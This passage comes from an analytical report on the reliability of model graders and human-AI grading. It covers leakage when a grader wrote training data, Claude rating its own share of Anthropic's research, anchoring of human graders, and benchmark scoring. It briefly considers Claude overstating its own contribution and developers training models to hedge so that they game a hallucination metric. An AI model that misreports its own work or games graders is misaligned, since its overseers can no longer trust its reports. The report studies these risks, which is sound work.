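The second and third rows show that naming the model that wrote the training data may not reveal leakage. A Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers wrote the training data for a new Mistral model, which GPT-4o then graded. Most of the leakage remained, although a developer disclosing the data's source would have written only "Mistral".

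Leakage also rose with the share of the training data that came from the source, with no threshold below which it disappeared. Training on the source's preferences between pairs of answers, instead of on answers the source wrote, lowered the leakage score from 23.6% to 5.2%. Learning to write like the grader seems to have mattered more here than learning what it prefers.

The graders couldn't reliably recognise answers from the models trained on their text, with accuracy between 30% and 53%. But a simple classifier could tell three such models apart 82% of the time, so the training had left detectable traces. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting reduced it almost as much.

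The main experiment shows that a model's score depends on whether the grader wrote its training data, but without human grades it can't show which grader was right. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues used pairs of answers that people had already compared. One answer in each pair came from a model related to GPT-4 through its training, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. The grader's errors favoured the related model by 17.8 percentage points. Without an unrelated grader's judgments of the same pairs, it is hard to separate the effect of the training from that of other factors, such as answer length.

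These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones. The effect also looked modest on a real leaderboard. AlpacaEval 2.0, which used GPT-4 as its grader, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did on LMArena. That difference could still matter to a developer competing for first place.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

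Companies can also use a model to measure its own role in their work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that the index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says AI "leads" the work at this level.

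By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Claude also helped to produce these figures. Anthropic used internal records, including Slack messages. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* (2026) reports that in July the researchers sampled 20% of activity each week and a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models for the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that there was no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work was risky.

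The index measures who did the work, not how good it was, so the direction of any bias isn't obvious. Claude might overstate its own share if the records describe its coding in detail but leave out the conversation in which a researcher had the idea. It might understate its share if it treats any human instruction as close direction.

A constant bias can't explain the rise since February. If Claude had wrongly rated 5% of the work that wasn't AL4 as AL4, February's figure would have been at least about 5%, and it was below 1%. But AL3 and AL4 are hard to tell apart, and by August most of the work was at AL3, where a slightly generous rating would move it to AL4. Suppose Claude recognised all the AL4 work in August but also rated 10% of the remaining work as AL4. The true figure would then be (0.26 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or about 18%. That would still be a large increase, though about a third smaller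 than the reported one.

Anthropic checked whether the mix of tasks had changed. TecnoAndroid reports that a comparison with a set of tasks from January 2026 found no increase in entirely new kinds of work done by people. This check is useful because the index could mislead if staff had moved on to new work as Claude took over the old. But it doesn't test whether Claude assigned the right levels. To test that, Anthropic could take a random sample of a few hundred tasks and ask the people who did them to rate them before seeing Claude's ratings. Someone outside the company could review some of the cases.

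Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor measurements like these. The public may still be unable to check the results. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, addresses the broader question of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to prevent other AI developers from seeing confidential information. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

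### Fresh human grades and other remedies

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an article that accompanies Dietz's paper, argues that developers can also build into their systems any safeguard that evaluators might use against circularity, such as combining several graders, varying the prompts or keeping the labels secret. It also warns that graders from different model families share much of their training data.

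This objection does not seem to justify dismissing these measures. Leakage fell from 23.6% to 2.8% when the grader came from an older series of the same family, so a more distant grader can help a lot. A panel of unfamiliar graders might stay useful for years, but evaluators need human grades to find out when it no longer is.

Dietz argues that developers can't build human judgement into a system in the same way. Strictly, this is true only of new judgements, because developers can train a model to predict old human grades, and later models may learn from published ones. People therefore have to grade the outputs of current systems.

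In the invented example of the filtered system, 200 fresh human grades would reveal about 35 wrong answers that the grader had passed. The corrected score would be 83%, give or take five points, instead of 100%. The grader's own verdicts would add nothing to this estimate, because it passes every answer. A completely circular grader therefore doesn't reduce the number of human grades the evaluator needs.

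When scoring is only partly circular, more of the evaluation can be salvaged. Li and colleagues tried several ways to reduce a 17.8-point bias towards models like Vicuna. Neither prompting the grader to avoid the bias nor paraphrasing the answers helped, and having the grader reason step by step reduced the bias only to 15.6 points. Adjusting the grader's scores using a separate set of examples worked best, reducing the bias to 7.3 points.

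People can also write material that the grader couldn't have produced itself. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a guide on the University of New Hampshire's website, recommends "nuggets", specific pieces of information that a good answer to a question should contain. Experts decide which nuggets matter, and a model checks whether each answer includes them. HealthBench divides the work similarly. According to the guide, nuggets were an effective safeguard in an earlier experiment, as long as AI hadn't generated them.

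For this to work, the nuggets have to contain something the model wouldn't produce itself. If the question is how to prepare for a hospital stay, any language model would produce the sensible nugget "Bring a list of your medicines." A nurse might add that patients at this hospital often go home without a supply of their new medicine because the pharmacy closes at five. Evaluators could test their nuggets by having the grader write its own list for each question and counting how many of the experts' nuggets appear in it. If nearly all of them do, the experts have added little protection. Dietz admits that people find it increasingly difficult to write material that outsmarts the models.

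Another limitation of nuggets is that they mostly reward what an answer includes. An answer could contain every nugget along with a dangerous mistake that nobody anticipated, so evaluators still need people to read some whole answers.

Evaluators can repeat the comparison between model and human grades whenever the systems change. Dietz proposes doing this in every development cycle, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* also discusses yearly revalidation. A new comparison should include systems that use the grader or learned from its text, because agreement on other systems is weak evidence of agreement on these. Evaluators who have no such systems yet can make some, as Clarke and Dietz did by re-ranking old submissions. This took no new human grades for the original passages, so evaluators can find out with little effort how a grader might fail before developers adopt it.

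Annual validation suits a competition such as TREC, where teams submit at a fixed time and assessors are already available. It works less well for a company that may try hundreds of versions of a system between validations and keep whichever scores highest. Each choice favours versions that benefit from the grader's errors, even if nobody intends it. The company can keep using the grader to choose among versions, but it should have people compare the final version with the one it would replace.

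## Whether a human assisted by a model still judges independently

Fresh human grades protect against circular scoring only if people reach them without the model's help. Suppose a doctor sees that a model has given an answer 4 out of 5, and then gives it 4 herself. She may have read the answer carefully and agreed, or skimmed it and found no reason to object, but the evaluator records the same 4 in both cases.

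Two known biases, anchoring and automation bias, could affect her. Anchoring is the tendency to stay near the first value one sees, especially a plausible one. If the screen had shown a 2, she might have settled on 3. Automation bias could lead her to accept the 4 because a machine gave it. A colleague's pencilled score can anchor people too, so hiding that a suggestion came from a model would not remove anchoring.

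Both biases raise the agreement between person and model. Suppose the doctor would agree with the model on 70% of answers if she worked alone, and that seeing its grade changes her mind in half of the remaining cases:

agreement after assistance = agreement alone + (1 − agreement alone) × share of disagreements given up

Suppose doctors working independently agree with a model's grades 70% of the time, and doctors who see those grades first give way in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. Agreement then rises to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 85%. An evaluator who knows only the 85% can't distinguish this model from a better one that independent doctors agree with 85% of the time. A doctor who always gave way would agree 100% of the time, even with a model that graded at random. High agreement after assistance therefore can't validate the model.

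### What suggestions do to labels, speed and confidence

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested whether model suggestions affect human labels. They hired 410 workers through the recruitment platform Prolific to label quotes from community conversations. Their main data set had 200 quotes from New Yorkers discussing vaccines and local services during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 20 possible labels. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without model suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list below the quote, as the same list marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options on the form.

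People who worked alone chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed, while those who saw its suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format. Seeing the suggestions therefore led a majority to choose roughly 70% to 80% of the labels that unassisted people would have rejected.

Workers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without them, although the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted workers reported more confidence in their answers, and they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unassisted group, so they probably weren't just clicking through. Workers found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were marked as AI-written. This fits anchoring better than a special trust in machines, though some workers may have guessed that the unmarked suggestions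 came from a model.

Crowd workers labelling subjective themes may be unusually easy to sway. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) examined how NIST's trained assessors handled a narrower question, whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supports the sentence that cites it. The assessors agreed exactly with GPT-4o 56% of the time on 22 topics they judged from scratch, and 72% of the time on 14 others where they saw its verdicts. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, rose from about 0.33 to 0.57. If the two sets of topics were equally hard, seeing the verdicts removed more than a third of the disagreements.

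Seeing the model's verdicts may have made the assessors more accurate. Another person regraded from scratch 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors. When the original assessor had worked unassisted, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Some assessors had missed a supporting statement in the middle of a passage, and seeing a verdict might have made them look again. One extra grader can't settle who was right, but the verdicts could have prevented some mistakes while causing others.

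In *AnnoABSA* (2026), a test of a tool for labelling opinions in text, model suggestions cut the average time per example from 35 to 24 seconds, but the test had only eight paired measurements. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) found little time saved and only a slight effect on judgement. Its annotators worked on FrameNet, a database of the situations that words describe. About 65% of the annotations in the final data set were machine suggestions that the annotators had partly kept and improved, and the annotators created another 17.5% from scratch. People may defer less when they have detailed rules to apply and can see that the suggestions often need correcting.

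A newer model would presumably make better suggestions than GPT-4 did, so deferring to it would lead to fewer grading errors on average. But people who are used to good suggestions may be less likely to notice a bad one.

### Scoring a model against labels it helped to produce

Schroeder and colleagues also scored the same model answers against different sets of the workers' labels, treating each set as correct. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when they replaced the unassisted labels with labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

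The suggestions could also have changed what a health department learned from the conversations. Unassisted people applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four quotes, while people who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. That motive for vaccination went from the rarest to a tie for the second most common.

Some of the assisted labels may have been better, since it is easy to overlook a suitable label in a list of 20. But the task had no correct answers to check them against, and agreement with GPT-4 would be high whether the labels were better or worse, so showing an improvement would require judges who hadn't seen the suggestions.

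Researchers still sometimes check a model by showing people its labels and asking them to correct any mistakes. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators reviewed a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 text fragments and agreed with it 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then tried hiding the labels, but went back to showing them for another 160 fragments. Having people correct labels they can see may be a good way to produce a cleaner data set, but it is a poor way to measure the model's accuracy.

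### Critiques and evidence that people can check

The best argument for assistance is that people working alone miss a lot. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out faults in code, with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python. The contractors spent about 50 minutes on each review but caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT. With CriticGPT's comments, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone, with fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than CriticGPT produced by itself.

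OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, people who read the critique lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The gap overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and some readers may have believed a false critique. But readers weren't simply deferring to the critic, since they found no serious problem in about three-quarters of the cases.

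A model's critique can be more useful than its grade because a person can check it. A programmer can test the criticism that line 12 lets users open files outside a permitted folder, but a rating of 3 out of 7 alone gives her nothing to test.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which parts of a model's work help people most. To check the accuracy of sentences from Gemini's answers, the model searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Workers recruited through Prolific judged 280 sentences on which the model had low confidence and was right about 60% of the time. The workers were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw the search results and selected quotes. No other form of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

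The quotes raised the workers' accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences that the model had judged correctly. They did no detectable harm on sentences it had misjudged, where accuracy was 64% with the quotes and 62% without. Workers who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86% when the model was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted workers when it was wrong. A verdict shown with only a confidence level also misled people, while a verdict alone had no statistically clear harmful effect.

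In a later round, when the workers had more practice, the average accuracy of unassisted workers on all the sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Even the quotes no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate. An evaluator who tests an assistant on beginners may therefore be wrong about its effect on the same people a few months later.

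A model's written reasons are risky to rely on because they may come after the grade. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, had models review 98 pieces of health research, with and without the scores that human specialists had already given. When the supplied score corrected the model's own, the points in its review changed too. A model given a wrong score might produce reasons to match, so a person who finds those reasons convincing shouldn't count them as separate evidence for the grade. The model reviews were also more reliable in covering the strengths that specialists had noted than the weaknesses, so an evaluator who wants help finding faults may need a model trained or instructed to look for them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which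 would defeat the purpose of including a person.

### Undeclared help from a model

Human graders can also consult a model without telling the evaluator. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarising task. They were unsure whether this applied to tasks less suited to language models.

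More recent evidence suggests that the rate of model use depends heavily on where evaluators recruit. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys about drones and privacy with 250 people in July and August 2025. Signs such as pasted text suggested that under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk had used a model for at least one written answer, though the researchers couldn't confirm individual cases. The rates for grading may differ because choosing a grade is faster than writing a paragraph, but a model could still save workers time on reading long answers carefully.

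Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written responses from crowd workers. Of these 100, 58 had used crowd workers to evaluate model outputs and 44 had seen signs of language-model use in their data. More than half of those 44 had excluded the suspect responses, while 14% had included at least some without special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

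Undeclared help is especially harmful in a human audit sample. In the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, people passed 4 percentage points fewer answers than the model grader did, which lowered the estimated score from 82% to 78%. If people had copied 30% of their audit grades from the model grader, the difference would have shrunk to 2.8 points and the estimate would have been 79.2%. If they had copied 80%, the estimate would have been 81.2%, and the model grader would have looked almost unbiased.

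Evaluators can record keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs, but a person who only clicks on a grade leaves no text to examine. Evaluators can also add honeypots, which are instructions that people can't see but an AI agent reading the page may follow. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends making this text impossible to select, so that people don't copy it by accident. Honeypots may miss a person who reads a model's verdict on their phone and enters it by hand. To detect this, evaluators could include answers that popular models are known to misjudge and check which graders make the same mistake.

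Asking people not to use AI may help too. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among the 50 Prolific workers they asked not to use it, though use on Prolific was already low. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but lowered the quality of the data. An evaluator who needs independent grades may do better by recruiting more carefully than by adding restrictions for workers who are unwilling to work without AI.

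### Grade first, then look

Evaluators can get both an independent grade and the model's help by having each person save a first grade, then look at the model's grade or critique and decide whether to change their own. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a data set about inferring people's attributes from what they say, made their first judgements before seeing the model's. The model's judgements then revealed some labels the annotators had missed. For example, they had not labelled an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign of a vegetarian speaker.

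If evaluators keep the grades people give before and after seeing the model's grade, they can use the first to test the model grader and the second, which may be more accurate, to score the evaluated model. Comparing the two also shows how often people change their grades after seeing the model's, but not how often those changes are correct. This method saves no time on the initial reading. People may also learn to anticipate the model's grades over hundreds of answers, so evaluators shouldn't assume that later initial grades are as independent as earlier ones.

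### A blind second grader

Evaluators can have one person grade with the model's help and a second person grade the same answers without seeing the model's output or the first person's grades. The second set of grades is independent of the model's help, even if the first person deferred to the model on every answer. This means paying two people, but to limit the cost, the second can grade only a random subset. When the two disagree, a third person should decide the grade without knowing which grade was given with the model's help.

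Blind grading can reveal unwelcome disagreement between graders. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people and a model independently graded 60 test cases from an AI application. The model's kappa was 0.44 with one person and 0.15 with the other. If both people had seen the model's verdicts first, the figures would probably have been higher and closer together, and the evaluators might not have learned how much the model's agreement with a human grader depended on the person.

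### Sending only doubtful cases to people

According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling historical documents, the dominant way to combine people and language models in annotation is to pass a case to a person when the model's confidence is low. This can work well when people are better than the model at those cases.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested it on all 1,918 sentences in their study. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. People decided the verdicts for the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or lower.

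| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Model, with people deciding doubtful cases | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with search results and quotes shown to people | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Escalation beat both the model and the people working alone, and people judged only 15% of the sentences. Practice may explain part of the further gain in the last row, because some of those workers had taken part in earlier rounds. In the later round with practised workers, escalation reached 90.3% without assistance.

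However, the human graders never saw most of the model's mistakes. The model was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 doubtful ones. Its confidence on the other 125 was high enough to keep them from human review. Even perfect human graders could therefore have raised the overall accuracy to only 93.5%. Because this measure of doubt detects inconsistency, it gives full confidence to a wrong verdict that the model repeats in all 50 runs.

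This model's confidence was fairly well calibrated, meaning it was right more often when it was more confident. Other graders may be worse. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) says it is unclear whether a model grader can recognise when it lacks enough basis for a verdict. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), model graders reported larger gaps between competing systems than clinical specialists did. A grader that exaggerates differences would probably send too few close calls to people.

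*Double Triangle Annotation* checks whether independent models agree instead of relying on one model's confidence. This should catch mistakes that only one of them makes, but models can also agree on a wrong answer, as Kohli's panel of nine showed.

A random audit would still include some of the model's confident mistakes. In the DeepMind study, a random sample of 200 of the 1,638 sentences that the model decided alone would contain about 15 errors. But the Prolific workers would have been poor auditors, because the overall figures imply that their majority vote was right on about 82% of the 1,638 sentences, compared with 92% for the model. Most disagreements would therefore have been the workers' mistakes. Auditing a confident model requires graders who are more accurate than the model on the cases it decides, and they will usually cost more than the people who grade the doubtful ones.

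## How the choice of grader changes reliability benchmarks

Grading mistakes distort results most on benchmarks that count rare failures. A grader that wrongly fails 2% of good answers takes about one point off the score of a system that is right 60% of the time. If the system is right 99% of the time, the same grader roughly triples its apparent failure rate, from 1% to 3%.

Real graders also miss failures. Suppose a grader marks 2% of good answers as failures and catches only 70% of bad ones. A system that fails 1% of the time would then have a measured failure rate of 2.7%, and one that fails 2% of the time would have a measured rate of 3.4%. The second system fails twice as often as the first, but its measured rate is only about a quarter higher. About three-quarters of the first system's reported failures would be good answers.

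### Short questions with reference answers

Google's SimpleQA Verified asks 1,000 short factual questions, such as an artist's date of birth, which models must answer from memory. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, used GPT-4.1 to compare each response with a reference answer and put it in one of three classes:

- **Correct:** the response gives the reference answer and doesn't contradict it.
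- **Incorrect:** the response contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively.
- **Not attempted:** the response doesn't commit to an answer and doesn't contradict the reference.

A hedged response can be graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "probably Malia and Sasha, but I'd have to check" is correct, while "It may be James, but please verify this" is incorrect. A response that lists several possible pairs of names without choosing one is graded not attempted, so a model can't get credit by naming every candidate.

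Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times with the original SimpleQA grader and read the ones with the most disagreement. Many were soft refusals, claims that the information didn't exist, or approximate numbers. They then clarified the rules on hedging and gave the grader an acceptable range for numerical answers. For example, the old grader had failed an answer of 8,333 UN volunteers because the reference was 8,282, and the new one passed it. On the same 1,073 questions, rewriting the numerical references as ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. That 1.9-point gain is larger than the 0.4-point gap between GPT-5 and o3 in the paper's final results.

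Artificial Analysis' own factual benchmark, AA-Omniscience, makes hedging more important. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, told models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. They added a fourth class, "partially correct", for answers at the wrong level of detail. The benchmark reports a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and a hallucination rate:

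hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

One reliability measure is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. If the grader misreads one hedge in ten as a wrong answer, this share rises.

| | Graded correctly | One hedge in ten misread |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 680 | 680 |
| Not attempted | 300 | 270 |
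| Incorrect | 20 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 68% |
| SimpleQA Verified's F1 score | 80% | 79% |
| AA-Omniscience's net score | 66 | 63 |
| Hallucination rate | 6% | 16% |

(The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones.) The hallucination rate more than doubles, while accuracy doesn't change. The rate also becomes more sensitive to grading errors as models become more accurate. If a grader misreads hedged answers on 1% of all questions, the rate rises by about three points for a model with 68% accuracy and by ten points for one with 90% accuracy.

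Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, gives Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Hedges misread as wrong answers can therefore make up at most 4% of Argon's responses that weren't correct. However, the grader could also have counted tentative wrong answers as refusals, which would make the rate too low.

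The two benchmarks may also treat the same hedge differently. If a model writes "I don't know, but I think it was Alvin Goldman" and the reference answer is Carl Ginet, SimpleQA Verified's rules count the response as incorrect because it commits to a wrong name. AA-Omniscience's 2025 instructions would probably count it as "not attempted" because it contains "I don't know". A developer could therefore lower a model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience by training it to put "I don't know" before each uncertain guess, without reducing the number of wrong names it gives users.

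Those instructions are not entirely consistent about numbers either. They count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. Two graders following different examples will score some answers differently.

Evaluators can avoid the problem of hedged answers by scoring refusals and wrong answers the same way. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI reports plain accuracy, and in August 2026 it began telling models not to abstain and retired its earlier scores. The results now depend less on how the grader reads hedges, but they no longer show whether a model admits ignorance when allowed to.

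With short reference answers, replacing the grader may not change the ranking much. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only grader with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 on FACTS Parametric, a similar Google benchmark. It reports that the models' ranking stayed the same. This is reassuring about family preference, because a Gemini grader might have favoured Gemini models. But Gemini also supplied one of the panel's three votes, and the comparison doesn't show that the error rates were right.

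### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Checking whether a long response stays faithful to a document is harder. FACTS Grounding gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words) and a request, such as summarising a medical study, and tells it to use only the document. The response passes only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. It also fails if it avoids the request, because otherwise a model could score well by writing one vague, safe sentence.

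Version 1 used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as graders. Version 2 keeps the same prompts but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as graders and averages their scores. Cheng and colleagues chose models from two developers because models tend to favour their own outputs.

The researchers tested possible graders on 320 responses that people had rated, 252 as faithful and 68 as unfaithful. The table shows error rates calculated from the published precision and recall. Each grader used the instructions from its own version of the benchmark.

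| Grader | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses failed | All responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 83% | 49% | 77% |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 73% | 68% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 99% | 15% | 96% |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 88% | 29% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 79% | 28% | 77% |

Before the check for avoided requests, the version 1 panel would give these 320 responses an average score of 86%, and the version 2 panel would give them 70%. Someone who compared scores from the two versions might conclude that models had become much less faithful, when only the graders had changed. The version 1 panel's average is about seven points higher than the average from human graders, and the version 2 panel's is about eight points lower.

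The new panel is nevertheless much better at telling faithful responses from unfaithful ones. If its error rates were the same for every model, a true gap of 10 points between two models would appear as 3.6 points with the new panel and 1.3 with the old one. These estimates are rough because the test had only 68 unfaithful responses. Cheng and colleagues chose the new graders based on their results on this test, so the new panel may do slightly worse on other responses.

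Cheng and colleagues chose the graders by macro-F1. A grader that passed everything would have scored 79% on raw agreement, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%) and GPT-5 (72%).

Averaging scores from two developers' graders reduces the effect of family preference but doesn't treat every developer equally. If each grader gave its own family four extra points, Gemini and GPT models would each gain two points on average and Claude models none. In December 2025, the four highest scores on FACTS Grounding went to three Gemini models and GPT-5. Family preference can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's o3 scored 36% and GPT-5.1 50%, both below Claude Opus 4.5's 62%.

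### Journalists as graders

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC used human graders for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in 14 languages. Their criteria included accuracy, sourcing, separating opinion from fact, and providing context. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

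This design avoids some of the difficulties with model graders. A journalist can open the cited article to check whether it supports the answer, and can recognise when a quotation is misleading in its context. But the headline figure depends heavily on how strict the journalists were, because one significant fault is enough for an answer to count as faulty. If journalists wrongly found a significant fault in 5% of sound answers on each of four criteria, and these mistakes were independent, they would count 19% of completely sound answers as faulty.

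Journalists who know which assistant they are grading may also judge it by its reputation. Removing the name would help, though graders can still recognize an assistant by its style, as with GDPval. Journalists might also grade AI assistants more harshly in general, because assistants compete with broadcasters for readers. Evaluators could test for this by mixing in short answers written by journalists, in the same format, and checking how often graders found faults in them.

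These biases matter less for the study's largest difference, between Gemini and the other assistants. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant. A bad reputation would have to sway graders strongly to produce a gap that large, especially on sourcing, which other people can check. The 45% figure is less certain, and it describes assistants from 2025. Newer versions may do better or worse.

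### Regrading the same answers

Researchers can isolate a grader's effect by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the model that grades them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) did this on four data sets that people had already labelled. It compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, four successive releases of MiniMax M2, and two other models as graders. The table shows how often the graders matched the human labels.

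| Data set | Smallest Qwen3 (1.7B) | Largest Qwen3 (32B) | Best grader tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (419 pairs, designed to mislead graders) | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (894 pairs) | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (1,997 pairs) | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (200 single answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

A grader about 19 times larger was much better on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM, and it seemed worse on Judge's Verdict. Moving from one MiniMax release to the next never changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a larger or newer grader will do better on a given benchmark.

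Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar scores either, because two graders' mistakes can favour different systems. Yang and colleagues measured graders' accuracy but didn't rank the systems that wrote the answers, so their study can't show how often a new grader changes a leaderboard. In Lee and colleagues' ranking experiment, described earlier, one grader's raw scores usually reproduced the human ranking, while another's never did.

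The software that processes a grader's verdicts can also change the result. Yang and colleagues had two models debate which answer was better, and their program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. Debate appeared to raise accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate because they hadn't saved the raw responses or recorded which verdicts the program could read. If unreadable verdicts are common, this default favours the system whose answers appear first, regardless of either model's judgement.

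A constant adjustment may not be enough to connect an old grader's scores with a new one's. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) concludes that a new version can change the general level of scores, the order of the answers and the grader's ability to tell answers apart. The paper recommends having the new grader score a fixed set of answers from the same field before using it. Three invented systems that scored 60, 62 and 70 under the old grader show what this test might find:

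| New scores | What changed | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| 64, 66, 74 | The new grader is four points more generous | Adjust the scores |
| 66, 64, 74 | The first two systems have changed places | Regrade the old answers |
| 70, 70, 70 | The grader can no longer tell the systems apart | Don't use the new grader |

Subtracting four points works in the first case but can't restore the order in the second. The test also doesn't show which order was right.

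### When the grader makes a system look inconsistent

To test whether a system is dependable, evaluators often run each task several times. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks for AI agents and found that agents that could solve a task often solved it in only some runs. Several recent papers measure this consistency with pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds on all k attempts at a task.

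Grading errors accumulate quickly on this measure. Suppose a system is always right, but the grader wrongly fails 5% of its answers at random. Each run has a 95% chance of passing, so the chance that all five pass is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Over 20 runs, it falls to 36%. All of this apparent unreliability comes from the grader.

This calculation assumes errors are equally likely on every task. The table compares this case with two other ways a grader could wrongly fail 5% of the same system's answers. The last row gives Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks.

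| | No grading errors | 5% of answers at random, on every task | Half of the answers, on 10% of tasks | Every answer, on 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
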